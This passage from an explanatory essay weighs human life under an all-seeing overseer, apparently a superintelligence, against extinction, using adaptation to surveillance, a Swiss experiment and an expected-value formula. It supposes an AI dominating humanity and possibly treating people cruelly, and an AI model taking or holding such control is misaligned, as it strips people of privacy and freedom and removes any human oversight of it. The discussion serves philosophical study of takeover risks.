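All these benefits require an observer that cares about the people it watches, or at least needs them healthy and orderly. The Egyptian officials acted on the cash shortage, but an overseer that watched only for threats to itself might see a man beat his wife and do nothing. People would then lose their privacy without gaining any protection. An overseer could also protect people from one another very effectively while treating them badly itself.

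### Getting used to it

People might mind constant surveillance less over time. Karpa cites a model in which people start to communicate freely again as they notice the surveillance less. But adapting can also mean finding somewhere else to hide. A family with cameras in its home, for example, might seem untroubled because it saves its private conversations for walks outside. People under an overseer might have no unwatched place to talk.

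In the Swiss experiment, comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.013 points from one prompt to the next. Over six weeks, the total rise was 18 × 0.013, or roughly 0.23 points, slightly more than the drop caused by a single surveillance story. But the subjects of the stories kept changing, and people became less willing to disclose personal information over the same period, so this is only weak evidence that they were getting used to surveillance.

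Children born under an overseer would have no earlier life to miss. If it never punished anyone, they might think about it as rarely as most people think about satellites. An outsider could still regret that they had never had a private conversation, even if they did not regret it themselves.

### Compared with extinction

Whether such a life would be better than extinction depends partly on what makes a life good. If only people's experiences matter, losing places to hide is bad to the extent that it makes people unhappy or stops them from relieving their own suffering. On this view, a healthy, well-fed population under a gentle overseer could live better than most people in history have. A cruel overseer could make life worse than not existing, and people who could not hide from it would suffer more.

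If freedom matters in itself, everyone under the overseer would lack something important, however content they were. Yet they would not necessarily be better off dead. Enslaved people were dominated about as completely as anyone has been, and most of them still struggled to stay alive and keep their families together. But they had some hidden space and could hope that slavery would end, so their example may not apply to people with neither.

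Sparrow argues that people should not build a superintelligence, so he compares life under one with life as it is now. He does not claim that being its pet would be worse than being dead. Luck uses the example of a flight to explain the difference between these two comparisons. Most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they expect to arrive safely. They would not board if the best they could hope for was to survive a hijacking, but they might still much rather be hijacked than crash.

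Hope for a better future also counts in favour of survival, because extinction is permanent. Let *p* be the probability that people eventually regain their freedom, *R* the value of the future if they do, and *L* its value if they never do. If extinction counts as zero, survival has an expected value of

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *R* is 10 and *L* is −1, so that permanent life under the overseer is somewhat worse than nothing. Survival is then better than extinction if *p* is more than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If *L* is above zero, survival is better even with no hope of release. Losing hidden space could make survival less valuable by lowering both *L*, because life would be less bearable, and *p*, because people would have nowhere to prepare.

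Not everyone would accept this calculation. Setting extinction at zero leaves out the harm to the billions of people who would die, which is a further reason to prefer survival. The calculation also counts good lives that never begin as a loss, but some philosophers deny that anyone is worse off for never having been born. Others would deny that a large value of *R* for distant generations justifies misery for the people who live through the wait.

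The estimate of *L* also depends on whose judgement should count. People alive today know what privacy is like and might rate a life without it very low. People born under the overseer might rate the same life highly, but Timothy Mitchell's objection to Scott, that power can shape what people want, would apply to them. Someone who trusts their judgement will put *L* higher than someone who thinks the overseer has taught them to expect too little.
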